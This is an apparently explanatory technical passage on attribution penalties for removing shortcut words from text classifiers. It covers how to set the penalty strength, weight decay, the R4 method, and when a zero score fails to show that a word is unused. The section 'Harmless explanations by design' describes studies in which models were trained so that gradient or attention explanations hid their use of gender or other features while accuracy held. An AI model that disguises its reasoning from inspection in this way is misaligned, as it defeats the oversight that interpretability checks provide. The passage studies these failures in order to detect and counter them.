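Unfiltered proposals from the language model were no better than simple word statistics, so much of the benefit comes from the checks. The ten words with the strongest statistics were all insults, while UNMASK found terms for six of the eight identities, missing only "male" and "female". But word statistics scored higher than UNMASK, 69.3 to 66.0, with another training method that combines BERT with a second model that uses only the patterns. With this method, UNMASK produced fewer false alarms but missed more toxic comments about the groups.

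Human checks remain useful because six of 100 rewritten texts in an audit did not keep the correct label. A rewrite may also change more than the pattern. When several patterns occur together, UNMASK usually removes them all, so the effect of each one may be smaller than it seems. Wang and colleagues found that the words language models generated as reasons for their decisions were less reliable than attribution scores for detecting biased predictions. Detecting biased predictions is a different task from proposing patterns, but this result is another reason to test a language model's suggestions before training on them.

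Ravuru and Srivastava did not use their patterns in an attribution penalty. If a pattern consists of particular words, a developer could replace D-Ref's list in the penalty with the words that pass the third stage. UNMASK can also detect word overlap and text length, but a penalty on particular words can't act on those patterns.

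## How strong the penalty should be

After choosing the words, a developer has to set the penalty strength, λ. If λ is too low, the model keeps relying on "football". If it's too high, the model loses information that might have helped, because a shortcut word is often still correlated with the label in the target corpus. The best value depends on how much weaker that correlation is in the target corpus than in the source corpus, which a developer can't measure from a single source corpus.

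### The trade-off in a linear model

Let y be the label, s a shortcut and c a sound feature, all treated as numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In the source corpus, y has a correlation of 0.9 with s and 0.7 with c, and s and c have a correlation of 0.63. The model predicts y as w_s·s + w_c·c. The attribution score of s is w_s·s, and its average square is w_s², so training with a squared penalty minimises

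E(y − w_s·s − w_c·c)² + λw_s².

Setting the derivatives with respect to the two weights to zero gives

(1 + λ)w_s + 0.63w_c = 0.9 and 0.63w_s + w_c = 0.7,

and therefore

w_s = 0.459/(0.603 + λ) and w_c = 0.7 − 0.63w_s.

As λ grows, the weight moves from the shortcut to the sound feature. The table gives the average squared error in the source corpus and in two target corpora. In the first target, the shortcut's correlation falls to 0.5 with y and to 0.35 with c. In the second, the shortcut is unrelated to both. The sound feature's correlation with y stays at 0.7 in all three corpora.

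| λ | Weight on s | Weight on c | Error in the source | Error, weaker shortcut | Error, unrelated shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

When the shortcut is unrelated to the label, the unpenalised model's error is above 1, which is worse than always predicting 0, and an infinite penalty is best. But when the shortcut is only weaker, λ = 1 gives a lower error than either no penalty or an infinite one. That error, 0.44, is about as low as any linear model could get in that target.

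In this example, s and c are correlated only because both are correlated with y. If r is the correlation between s and y in the target, the error there is

0.51 − 1.02r·w_s + (1.397 − 0.882r)w_s²,

and the λ that minimises it is 1.257/r − 1.397. This gives 0 when r is still 0.9, about 0.4 when r is 0.7, 1.1 when r is 0.5 and 11 when r is 0.1. If the link reverses, the best weight on s is negative, and no penalty with a target of zero can produce that.

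*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives another way to read λ. Suppose the target is the same as the source except for independent noise with variance λ added to s. The expected squared error in the target is then the source error plus λw_s², which is what the penalised training minimises. Setting λ = 1 therefore corresponds to noise with the same variance as the shortcut. This is only an analogy for "football", because the word is either in a post or not.

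Rothenhäusler and colleagues also explain why complete protection makes a linear model predict less well on data that has changed only moderately. To withstand arbitrarily large changes in the features, the model has to rely only on what causes the label and ignore other correlations, even informative ones. They recommend protecting against changes up to a plausible size.

A penalty can also leave a neural network using a mixture of two rules. Ross and colleagues made small coloured images that a network could classify by either the four corner pixels or three pixels in the top row. Without a penalty, the network always used the corners. Raising the penalty on the corners shifted it to the top row, but over a wide range of strengths it used both.

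### Why λ doesn't carry over between studies

Liu and Avci tried values of λ from 1 to 100 million and chose 1 million for identity terms and 100,000 for toxic words. Bose and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 60 with scaled attention and DeepLIFT, and from 1 to 60 with Integrated Gradients. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, while Kennedy and colleagues reported results for 0.1 and 1. A larger λ in one paper doesn't necessarily mean a stronger penalty than in another, because λ multiplies quantities on different scales.

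How large the penalty weight λ should be depends partly on whether the score measures a change in the probability or in the logit, and no single factor converts one scale into the other. Suppose that adding "football" raises the logit by 2, so the squared occlusion score is 4. If the logit rises from −3 to −1, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.27, and the squared score on the probability scale is 0.049. Matching the logit penalty would then take a λ about 80 times as large. If the logit rises from 3 to 5, the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.99, and λ would have to be about 2,400 times as large.

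Liu and Avci scored the probability, but this only partly explains why their λ was so large. Without the penalty, the average score of "gay" was 0.272. With a λ of 1 million, a single occurrence with that score would add about 74,000 to a loss that is otherwise usually below 1. The penalty falls below 0.01 only when the score is smaller than 0.0001. Their penalty therefore nearly required zero attribution to the listed words, at least in the training comments.

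Training didn't break down, probably because Liu and Avci used Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a huge penalty doesn't cause huge steps. But the penalty can slow learning from comments without listed words, because their gradients are small compared with those from the penalty. This may be why the penalised network needed more passes through the data to reach its best performance.

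Studies also differ in how they combine the scores of several words. Liu and Avci add up the squared errors, so a comment with three identity terms can receive three times the penalty of a comment with one. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi and colleagues divide the total by the number of tokens in the text, which weakens the penalty on a given word in longer texts. If a text has one penalised word, λ = 1 with a sum is equivalent to λ = 20 with an average over 20 tokens, or λ = 400 with an average over 400. Batch size also matters if the software averages the classification loss over the posts in a batch but adds up the penalties. Going from 8 posts to 32 then makes the penalty four times as strong.

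Text length can also affect the scores themselves. Integrated Gradients divides a fixed total among the words, so each word's share tends to be smaller in a long text. Scaled attention scores have an attention weight as a factor, and these weights average 1/n in a text of n tokens.

In D-Ref, the total penalty can change from one pass to the next even when λ is constant, because it depends on how many words are on the list and how often they occur. With Waseem as the source and Dynamic as the target, the list had 22 entries after the second pass and 15 after the third.

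Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about the same size at the start of training. This rule avoids the problem of units. In their experiments, an error of a factor of ten in λ made little difference. But when the penalty was far larger than the classification loss, the network did no better than random guessing.

The linear model keeps the sound feature even under an infinite penalty. In a network, however, the same parameters process every word, so training can lower the score of "football" by making the output less sensitive to all words. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, observed this side effect when the scores weren't normalised.

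The rule is a reasonable place to start a search, but it doesn't take the target into account. After ordinary training, the linear model has an error of 0.16 and a w_s² of 0.58, so a λ of 0.28 makes the penalty equal to the error. Training with this λ lowers the error from 0.68 to 0.50 in the first target and from 1.32 to 0.89 in the second. A λ ten times as large would lower it slightly further in the first target, to 0.46, and much further in the second, to 0.54.

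### Which data can set λ

Developers normally choose the penalty strength, λ, by its performance on held-out data from the source. In the linear model, that would always select λ = 0, because the source error rises steadily with the penalty. Ross and colleagues warn that validation accuracy can be misleading when the training and validation data share a shortcut.

Liu and Avci chose λ using held-out Wikipedia comments, the same source as their training data, and still chose a very large value. The linear example assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out overfitting. A real network can overfit, and a penalty that reduces overfitting may improve results even on the source. Their method selects the λ that works best on more Wikipedia comments, which may not be the one that works best on other data.

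Settings that perform almost equally well on source data may also perform very differently on new data. Joshi and colleagues compared six losses, using input times gradient as the score, and tuned their models on a source dataset of short film reviews. Accuracy on that dataset was between 94.1% and 94.6% for all six, but on long film reviews it ranged from 84.5% to 95.5%. They compared losses rather than values of λ, but a developer choosing λ from the source results would face the same difficulty.

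*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes three ways to choose settings for a model that will face new kinds of data:

- **Source validation:** choose the setting that does best on held-out data from all the source datasets.
- **Leave one out:** train on all but one of the source datasets, test on the one left out, and repeat for each.
- **Target validation:** choose the setting that does best on labelled data from the target.

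The paper calls target validation an "oracle" because it uses information that a developer may not have. To limit this advantage, the paper allows each method only 20 evaluations on the target and doesn't use target data to decide when to stop training.

Bose and colleagues used target validation with fewer restrictions. For scaled attention and DeepLIFT, they tried 36 combinations of nine values of λ and four values for the share of words to inspect in each target post. For Integrated Gradients, they tried 28. They also used the target sample to decide when to stop training. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same sample but had no λ or word share to tune.

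Bose and colleagues tuned D-Ref's settings with one random seed, then ran the chosen settings with five seeds and tested them on other target posts. A setting that won by chance during tuning would lose its advantage in those tests, so the extra tuning doesn't imply that luck inflated D-Ref's test scores. But it did give D-Ref more opportunity to benefit from the target labels. A fairer comparison would give ordinary fine-tuning as many trials, for example with different learning rates.

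Target validation can account for much of a method's apparent success. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites the finding that most of the gains on Colored MNIST, a set of digit images with misleading colours, vanish when researchers can't use the test data to choose settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several targets at once, since it is harder to fit one setting to all of them. Bose and colleagues had three corpora but tuned D-Ref separately for each target, so their results don't show how well a single λ would work on a corpus without labels.

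Even a labelled target sample can be a poor guide. When Bose and colleagues trained on Waseem and tested on HatEval, ordinary fine-tuning had a macro-F1 of 59.4 on the validation sample but only 52.6 on the test set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation results predicted test results badly, and suggests the validation set had too few examples from the rarest groups. A sample of 1,000 posts may have the same weakness. If only ten are harmless posts about football, one extra mistake changes the accuracy on that group by ten percentage points.

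A developer without target labels could choose λ on a third corpus. The clinical study reserved one dataset for validation, and in some experiments gave it a spurious correlation weaker than in the training data but stronger than in the test data. In the linear model, suppose the correlation between the shortcut and the label is 0.7 in the validation corpus and 0.5 in the target. The λ that performs best in validation is then 0.4, which gives an error of 0.48 in the target. The best λ for the target would give an error of 0.44, and using no penalty would give 0.68. For hate speech, a developer could train on Waseem, choose λ on HatEval and test on Dynamic.

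With several source corpora, one can also choose the penalty strength λ by leaving out one corpus at a time. *Causal Regularization* (2022) proves for linear models that this kind of cross-validation can select a suitable strength. Its penalty relies on differences between the source datasets and protects only against certain kinds of change. If the source corpora all share a shortcut, cross-validation will choose too small a λ for randomly collected text.

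The developer can also test on text in which the shortcut can't help, such as template sentences or harmless news articles that contain the listed words. This can measure the benefit of a penalty without target labels, but not the loss of accuracy on real posts. The highest λ will often look best, so the developer also has to decide how much of that accuracy to give up. Of the two strengths Kennedy and colleagues tested, the stronger gave fewer false alarms on news texts but a lower F1 on Gab.

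### The loss on the source corpus

If D-Ref makes a model rely less on words that predict the label in the source corpus, the model's performance on that corpus should fall. The table gives macro-F1 on each source corpus's test set. The ordinary model is the same whichever target D-Ref is used for.

| Source → target | Ordinary fine-tuning | D-Ref, scaled attention | D-Ref, Integrated Gradients | D-Ref, DeepLIFT |
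|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → Dynamic | 43.3 | 39.7 | 40.5 | 37.1 |
| HatEval → Waseem | 43.3 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 38.1 |
| Dynamic → HatEval | 85.1 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Dynamic → Waseem | 85.1 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.3 |
| Waseem → HatEval | 85.4 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| Waseem → Dynamic | 85.4 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 80.7 |

Every score fell, which Bose and colleagues expected because D-Ref adapts the model to the target. The loss was about one point or less on Dynamic and between 3 and 6 points on HatEval. But HatEval's test set differs so much from its training data that a lower score there may not mean the model lost a useful shortcut.

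The two largest losses on Waseem, 6.6 and 4.7 points, had standard deviations of 8.0 and 6.4 over five runs, so one or two bad runs could account for most of the drop. The other losses on Waseem were at most one point. By comparison, when Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words from an older version of that corpus, a simpler classifier lost almost six points. D-Ref's penalty may have been too weak to remove much of the model's reliance on the listed words, or the lists may have left enough other words that predict the label.

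The comparison also overstates how much the penalty lowers performance on the source. Bose and colleagues selected the ordinary models on source validation data but the D-Ref models on target data. A model chosen for its performance on HatEval will usually do a little worse on Waseem, even if it was trained without a penalty. To isolate the effect of λ, they would have needed to test ordinary models selected on the target too.

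### The part that weight decay plays

Weight decay, which pulls all of a model's parameters towards zero, can change how well a penalty works. Heo and colleagues explain that a gradient penalty makes the output insensitive to a feature at the training examples, but not necessarily between them. Weight decay favours smoother functions, so the output is more likely to stay insensitive between the examples too.

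They proved a version of this for Gaussian processes, a type of model with an explicit setting for smoothness. Even if the gradient for the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature by δ can change the output by an amount that grows with δ × α/β. This ratio is small only when the model strongly favours smooth functions. In a test with two input features, a small network without weight decay learned a boundary that was straight at the training points but curved elsewhere. With strong weight decay, the whole boundary was nearly straight.

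Smoothing also weakens useful features. Heo and colleagues tested this on images with a digit in one half and a misleading cue in the other. Training with the gradient penalty made the network less sensitive to the whole image. The typical gradient for the misleading half was only 0.0023, but that was still about a quarter of the gradient for the digit.

Ghitu and colleagues discovered the importance of weight decay by accident. They had planned to measure how accuracy falls when fewer training images have masks marking the irrelevant features. With the other settings unchanged, the number of masks had almost no effect on any method that used weight decay. They then varied both the share of images with masks and the amount of weight decay.

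On Decoy MNIST, where a grey patch reveals the digit during training, the earlier methods lost accuracy quickly when weight decay was raised or lowered from its original value. The share of images with masks had no visible effect. One of Ghitu and colleagues' own methods, which searches for the worst change to the patch, behaved similarly. The exception was a method that computes a guaranteed upper limit on the gradients around each image. It needed no weight decay and failed only when no images had masks, as one would expect if its accuracy came from the penalty.

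The results were less clear on skin images with a planted coloured patch. Accuracy usually fell slightly with fewer masks, but weight decay still strongly affected the plain gradient penalty. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that in many earlier studies weight decay was either the main reason for the improvement or necessary for it.

This affects their main comparison too. The plain gradient penalty raised accuracy on the worst group of Decoy MNIST images from 22.4% to 85.4%, but they trained the ordinary network without weight decay, so the penalty may account for only part of the gain. In their main test with fewer masks, they tried to limit the influence of weight decay by reducing it in proportion to the share of images with masks. The fall in accuracy for the earlier methods could therefore come from weaker weight decay instead of missing masks.

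Ghitu and colleagues varied weight decay only on images, not on their film reviews. Bose and colleagues avoided the most obvious problem by training BERT with AdamW both with and without the penalty. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the loss, so a large penalty weight λ doesn't make the weight decay negligible.

Weight decay probably had little direct effect on their models. With batches of 8, six passes through Dynamic take about 24,000 steps. At their learning rate of 0.00001 and a common weight-decay setting of 0.01, each step shrinks the parameters by one part in ten million, which adds up to about 0.24% over training. Ghitu and colleagues' small digit network started from random parameters, so weight decay could affect what it learned much more.

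That makes weight decay an unlikely explanation for D-Ref's gains, but it also removes the smoothing that Heo and colleagues consider necessary for a gradient penalty to work beyond the training examples. BERT's pretraining may supply some smoothness, since fine-tuning changes its parameters only slightly. Bose and colleagues didn't vary weight decay, so it's unclear whether a higher value would make their penalty more effective or improve ordinary fine-tuning by the same one or two points.

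## Whether a low score means the word is no longer used

Once "football" scores zero in every training post, an attribution penalty has nothing left to reduce. The developer wants the output to stay the same when another word replaces "football", but a zero score doesn't guarantee this in either the training posts or new ones.

### Two counterexamples

Let s be 0 when "football" is absent and 1 when it is present, and let the classifier's output be F = 3s² − 2s³. The output is 0 without the word and 1 with it, so the word alone decides the label. But the gradient, 6s(1 − s), is zero at s = 0 and s = 1, the only values that occur in real posts. A penalty on the gradient, or on input times gradient, is therefore zero for every post in the corpus.

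The curve is steep only between the two values, where there are no real posts. Integrated Gradients does measure the slope there, and its score for the word is

∫₀¹ 6α(1 − α) dα = 1,

which is the full change in the output. Occlusion and DeepLIFT also give the word a score of 1.

Integrated Gradients has a different weakness. It can give a word a score of 0 in one post even though the model uses that word in others. Let F = s(c₁ − c₂), where c₁ is 1 if the post contains "commentator" and c₂ is 1 if it contains "stadium". "Football" then counts as evidence of hate next to "commentator" and as evidence against it next to "stadium". If a post contains all three words, the gradient for s at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the post is α − α = 0, so the score is 0. If the post contains "football" and "commentator" but not "stadium", the gradient is α, and the score is its average over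 the path, 0.5.

| Other words in the post | Effect of "football" on the output | Integrated Gradients score |
|---|---|---|
| "Commentator" and "stadium" | 0 | 0 |
| "Commentator" only | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Stadium" only | −1 | −0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the first row is correct, because deleting "football" from such a post changes nothing. But if every training post about football contains both other words, the penalty is zero throughout training, and the model may still flag a new post about a football commentator because of the word "football". The gradient and occlusion are also zero in those training posts. Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) tries other contexts but averages the results. If its samples contain "commentator" alone as often as "stadium" alone, the effects cancel and the score is again 0.

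### What a zero score can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, no rule based on certain attribution scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether the output is sensitive to a feature near a given input. The result applies to methods that are linear and have the completeness property, including Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

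A simple example is the function min(3s, c), where s is 1 if the post contains "football" and c is 1 if it contains an insult. When both words are present, the output is 1, and deleting "football" lowers it to 0. But Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the smaller quantity, here c, so the insult scores 1 and "football" scores 0, which is misleading even for the post being scored.

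The theorem is about the worst model in the class, and an ordinary trained classifier may be much better. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with tabular and image data. A penalty adds to the concern because it selects models for their low scores. Some of these models ignore the word, while others use it in ways the score misses.

Gradients are even less constrained. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) assumes that real data fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, and proves that a function with fixed values on that surface can have any derivatives in the directions that lead away from it. Text is an extreme case, since a vocabulary gives only a finite set of points in the embedding space. A flexible enough model could have zero gradients at every possible text without any change in its outputs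 for those texts.

### Harmless explanations by design

Several groups have built such mismatches on purpose. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images that left a network's output almost constant but turned its attribution map into any picture they chose. They changed only the images, not the network, so their result shows that the scores are fragile but doesn't show that training can exploit this.

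Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, altered the model instead. They trained a small second network to have large gradients on unimportant words but give every label about the same probability. They joined it to a fine-tuned BERT, layer by layer, and added the two outputs. BERT still determined the predictions, which matched the original ones 99% of the time on film reviews and 98% on natural language inference. But the second network dominated the gradients. On film reviews, the first word's average share of the total gradient score rose from 6% to 68%.

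They also hid a gender bias this way. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', after removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that it would learn to use gender. Before the change, a gender pronoun's gradient score was 15% above the average word's. Afterwards it was 56% below, although accuracy hardly changed (95.9% before and 95.5% after). Integrated Gradients still gave the pronouns a score more than 50% above average.

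This trick would not satisfy an ordinary penalty, which usually acts on a word's own gradient. Wang and colleagues report each word's share of the total score, and they reduced the pronouns' share by adding large gradients elsewhere. The pronouns' own gradients may not have fallen.

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) used a setup closer to an attribution penalty. They modified trained models so that several attribution methods no longer revealed the models' use of a sensitive feature, again with little change in accuracy.

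### The same effect from an ordinary penalty

None of this requires an intention to deceive. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, set out to mislead people who inspect a model, but their tool was a plain penalty on a word list:

L = L_class − λ log(1 − A),

where A is the share of attention that goes to the listed words. For BERT, they penalised the attention paid by the marker token at the start of the text and averaged the penalty over the sets of attention weights. The table gives their results with λ = 0.1. The last column is for models trained without the listed words.

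| Task | Listed words | Attention to them, no penalty | Attention to them, penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Accuracy, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | Gender words | 13.9% | 0.01% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Gender words | 80.8% | Under 0.001% | 100% | 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Sentiment of a review followed by an unrelated sentence | The whole review | 59.0% | Under 0.01% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 50.4% |
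| Admission to graduate school, from a reference letter | The applicant's rank and percentile | 2.6% | Under 0.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% | 68.2% |

The sentiment result is the clearest because accuracy stayed at 91% while attention to the review fell to almost nothing, and a model that ignored the review would have to guess. Pruthi and colleagues did choose the model with the least attention to the listed words among those saved during training that were within 2% of the original accuracy. But a developer who picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out source data also favours models that still use the shortcut.

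Smaller models kept using the penalised words in two ways. A network that reads a text in sequence can copy information about a word to its neighbours before the attention step. When the remaining attention to gender words was cut in such a network, it still identified the gender in over 99% of biographies. A simpler network that could not copy information made the words' embeddings larger instead, which offset their low attention weights. An attention weight of 0.001 on a value of 1,000 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a value of 2.

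The scaled attention score that Bose and colleagues penalised would detect the enlarged embeddings, because it also includes the gradient and so equals 1 in both of those cases. It could still miss information copied between positions. If BERT's early layers move information about "football" to the position of "the", a penalty on later attention to the position of "football" has little effect on how the model uses that information. Pruthi and colleagues blocked such copying between listed and other words in their BERT experiments, but ordinary BERT does not block it.

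An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some evidence, though not by design, that a model can still use words whose gradients are small. To keep BERT's gradients from interfering with those of the second network, they first fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on the input-times-gradient score of every token. After they joined the networks, the first word's share of the score on film reviews was 91% instead of 68%, so the gradients from BERT must have shrunk considerably. Accuracy was still 92.4%, compared with 92.7% for the original BERT, so the model must have been using the words of the review, its only source of information. Part of the reduction in gradients may come from smaller logits, which would lower every gradient without changing any label.

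However, when Wang and colleagues tried to train a language model directly to have misleading gradients, without a second network, its accuracy fell noticeably in preliminary experiments. A penalty on a few words constrains the model much less, so accuracy might fall less.

Training may also leave an undetected dependence in place. In a model that computes min(ks, c), Integrated Gradients gives "football" a score of k if k is below 1, and 0 if k is above 1. If k is 0.8, a penalty on this score pushes k towards 0, as intended. But if k reaches 3 in ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty does not change k, even though the model's output still depends entirely on "football" being there.

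No experiment here shows BERT evading an Integrated Gradients penalty in this way, and some evidence suggests such penalties can work. After Liu and Avci penalised identity terms in their small network, its toxicity probabilities for "I am gay" and "I am straight" became nearly equal, so the output had changed as well as the score. However, the size of the improvement in scores is a poor guide to how well a method works. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers with masks that marked the important regions. The methods improved accuracy on shifted data, but accuracy did not correspond strongly to how far the attributions had moved towards the marked regions.

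### Changing the irrelevant features during training

Heo and colleagues avoid relying on a score by training the model to give the right label whatever happens to the irrelevant features. Their loss is

L = L_class(x) + μ max L_class(x + m ⊙ ε),

where m is the mask that marks the irrelevant features, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, ε is a change of limited size, and μ sets the weight of the second term. The maximum asks for the change that does the most damage, which is hard to compute exactly, so they tried three approximations:

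1. Add random noise to the irrelevant features several times and average the losses.
2. Search for a harmful change by repeatedly moving the irrelevant features in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Give each irrelevant feature a range of values and calculate, layer by layer, the range that every unit could take. Then use the lowest possible logit for the correct label and the highest possible logits for the others.

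The ranges in the third method contain every allowed change, so the resulting loss is never too low. They also widen with each layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend this method only for networks with fewer than four layers, while BERT-base has 12.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in the image experiments, averaged over three runs. The cues were a coloured half of the image beside a digit, the background behind a leaf, and a patch on some skin images.

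| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Ranges | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Ranges and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On the digits, neither the penalty nor training with ranges worked well alone, but combining them almost removed the problem. Heo and colleagues explain this by comparing the gradients. The penalty weakened the network's response to the digit as well as to the cue. Training with ranges kept the digit's gradients about 20 times as large as the cue's, but the cue's gradients were still large.

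They also explain why changing the features works less well when many of them are irrelevant. Suppose D irrelevant features are exact copies of the label, and one sound feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training a linear model with random noise on the copies gives each copy a weight of 1/(D + K) and the sound feature a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10 and a single copy, the sound feature gets 91% of the total weight. With 90 copies it gets only 10%, because the noise in the copies averages out. A BERT token's embedding has 768 numbers, so adding independent noise to each of them may do little to hide a word.

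The obvious version for text changes whole words. A developer could copy each post about football, replace "football" with "cooking" or "politics", and keep the label. Training on the copies directly discourages reliance on the word and needs no gradients of gradients, but someone has to check that the label is still correct after each replacement. Heo and colleagues tested only images.

### Penalising the largest nearby gradient

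Ghitu and colleagues return to the gradient penalty but apply it to a region around each training example. Their method, R4, minimises

L = L_class + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇F(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖,

where ∇F is the gradient of the output and the maximum runs over all changes ξ to the irrelevant features no longer than ε. In the first counterexample, any such region that reaches s = 0.5 contains a gradient of 1.5, so the penalty would detect the shortcut.

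Unlike this objective, the formulas they then give for images measure how much the gradient *changes* between the original and altered image. A linear shortcut, F = ws, has the same gradient everywhere, so this change is zero however large w is. Their results on images are good, so their code probably penalises the gradient itself as well. Their description of the text version does not have this problem.

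For text, the altered inputs are real sentences. The adversarial version works as follows:

1. Find the words in the review that are on the list of spurious words.
2. Try each word on the list in place of the first one, and keep the replacement that gives the classification loss the largest gradient at that position.
3. Do the same for the next listed word, leaving earlier replacements in place.
4. Penalise the gradient for the altered review.

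The cheaper version uses random swaps instead.

When the method searches over whole words, it no longer checks the points between them. Suppose the output is 3s² − 2s³, where s = 1 for "spielberg" and s = 0 for "jonah". The gradient is zero at both words, so even a complete search over the two finds nothing to penalise, although replacing "spielberg" with "jonah" changes the output from 1 to 0.

The search probably helps for a different reason. The penalty uses the gradient of the classification loss, which equals the logit's gradient multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If "spielberg" makes the model 99.9% sure that a positive review is positive, the multiplier is 0.001 and the plain penalty is almost zero. Replacing the name with "jonah" could lower p to 0.001 and raise the multiplier to 0.999. If the logit's gradient is similar for both names,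 this makes the penalty about a thousand times as strong.

### Checking the proof

Ghitu and colleagues support R4 with a limit on how much the output can change. They assume that the gradient for the irrelevant features is never longer than δ anywhere in the region, and conclude that

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δε(1 + ε/2)

for any two inputs that differ only by an allowed change. The proof expands F around x′ and needs a limit on the second derivatives, known as the Hessian. They state that the limit on the gradient "trivially" gives the same limit on the Hessian, which is wrong. The function F = (δ/k) sin(ks) has a gradient no larger than δ, but its second derivative reaches δk. With k = 100, that is 100 times the supposed limit.

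The conclusion survives because the proof doesn't need second derivatives. By the mean value theorem, there is a point z on the straight line between x and x′ where

F(x) − F(x′) = ∇F(z) · (x − x′).

The whole line lies in the region, so the gradient at z is also within the limit. Therefore |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δε. This bound is tighter than the original. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 2, it allows a change of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

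The correction also weakens one of their arguments for preferring R4 to the method of Heo and colleagues, which is that the older method neglects the second-order term. That method limits the change in the output, which already includes terms of every order.

To use the guarantee, a developer needs a value of δ that holds throughout the region. Random and adversarial searches can't supply one because they may miss the largest gradient. Ghitu and colleagues' third version calculates ranges for the gradients and does give a safe value, but they report no results for it with BERT, so the evidence for BERT is only experimental.

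### Decoy IMDB

Their text experiment, Decoy IMDB, uses 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In each test review, they inserted one of the two names, chosen at random, at a random position. The names don't predict sentiment in the test reviews, so the test directly measures how much the model relies on them. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, with standard deviations.

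| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Gradient penalty, averaged over random word swaps | 74.0 ± 3.8 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
| R4, random swaps | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| R4, adversarial swaps | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

After ordinary training, BERT relied almost completely on the inserted names. It was right when the name matched the sentiment and wrong when it didn't, so its accuracy averaged 50%.

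The size of the improvement in the worst group is uncertain. Ghitu and colleagues don't say how many runs these figures come from. With three runs, the standard error would be about 2 points for the 15-point gain in average accuracy from adversarial swaps over the plain penalty, but about 13 points for the 18-point gain in worst-group accuracy. The spread is also odd. A run's worst group can't do better than that run's average, so a worst-group mean of 64.7% with a standard deviation of 19.7 implies some very bad runs. They may instead have averaged each group over the runs before picking the worst, in which case the worst group in a typical run did worse than 64.7%.

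The paper on adversarial R4 doesn't report how well BERT does when trained on the reviews without the planted names, so it's unclear how much of the damage from the names remained after adversarial R4. It also doesn't compare the method with deleting the names or swapping them at random in the training reviews. Either change would break the link between the names and the label and take almost no work.

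### Errors in the masks

The planted names also make the masks unusually reliable. To test the effect of mask errors, Ghitu and colleagues corrupted the masks in two image datasets with planted patches. They moved some masks far from the patch, shifted others slightly, and made others smaller or larger. Enlarging masks reduced accuracy the most, because it also suppressed useful parts of the image. Moving masks also reduced accuracy, especially when the masks were large, but shrinking them had little effect. They conclude that developers should prioritise the quality of masks over their number.

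Listing "genocide" or "kill" as spurious is like using a mask that is too large, because a hate-speech classifier often needs these words. The result for smaller masks is harder to apply to text. A mask that covers half of a patch still teaches the network to ignore part of that cue, but a list that omits "commentator" doesn't penalise that word at all, and Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may then rely on it more. They tested noisy masks only on images, so their results don't show how many mistakes a word list can contain before R4 does more harm than good.

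### Testing reliance directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a specific question about a model and answering it by running the model many times. To test whether a model still uses a penalised word, a developer can change the word in a sample of texts and record the outputs. The change must differ from the one used to compute the penalised score. If the developer penalised occlusion scores, replacing the word with padding again only checks whether the penalty lowered those scores.

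Swapping the word for another is usually the best test. For "football", the replacements could be other topics, such as "cooking" or "politics". For "women", they should be other protected groups, so that the correct label stays the same. Swapping one group for another can't detect a model that treats every group's name as a sign of hate, so the developer also needs to measure how often the model flags harmless sentences about these groups.

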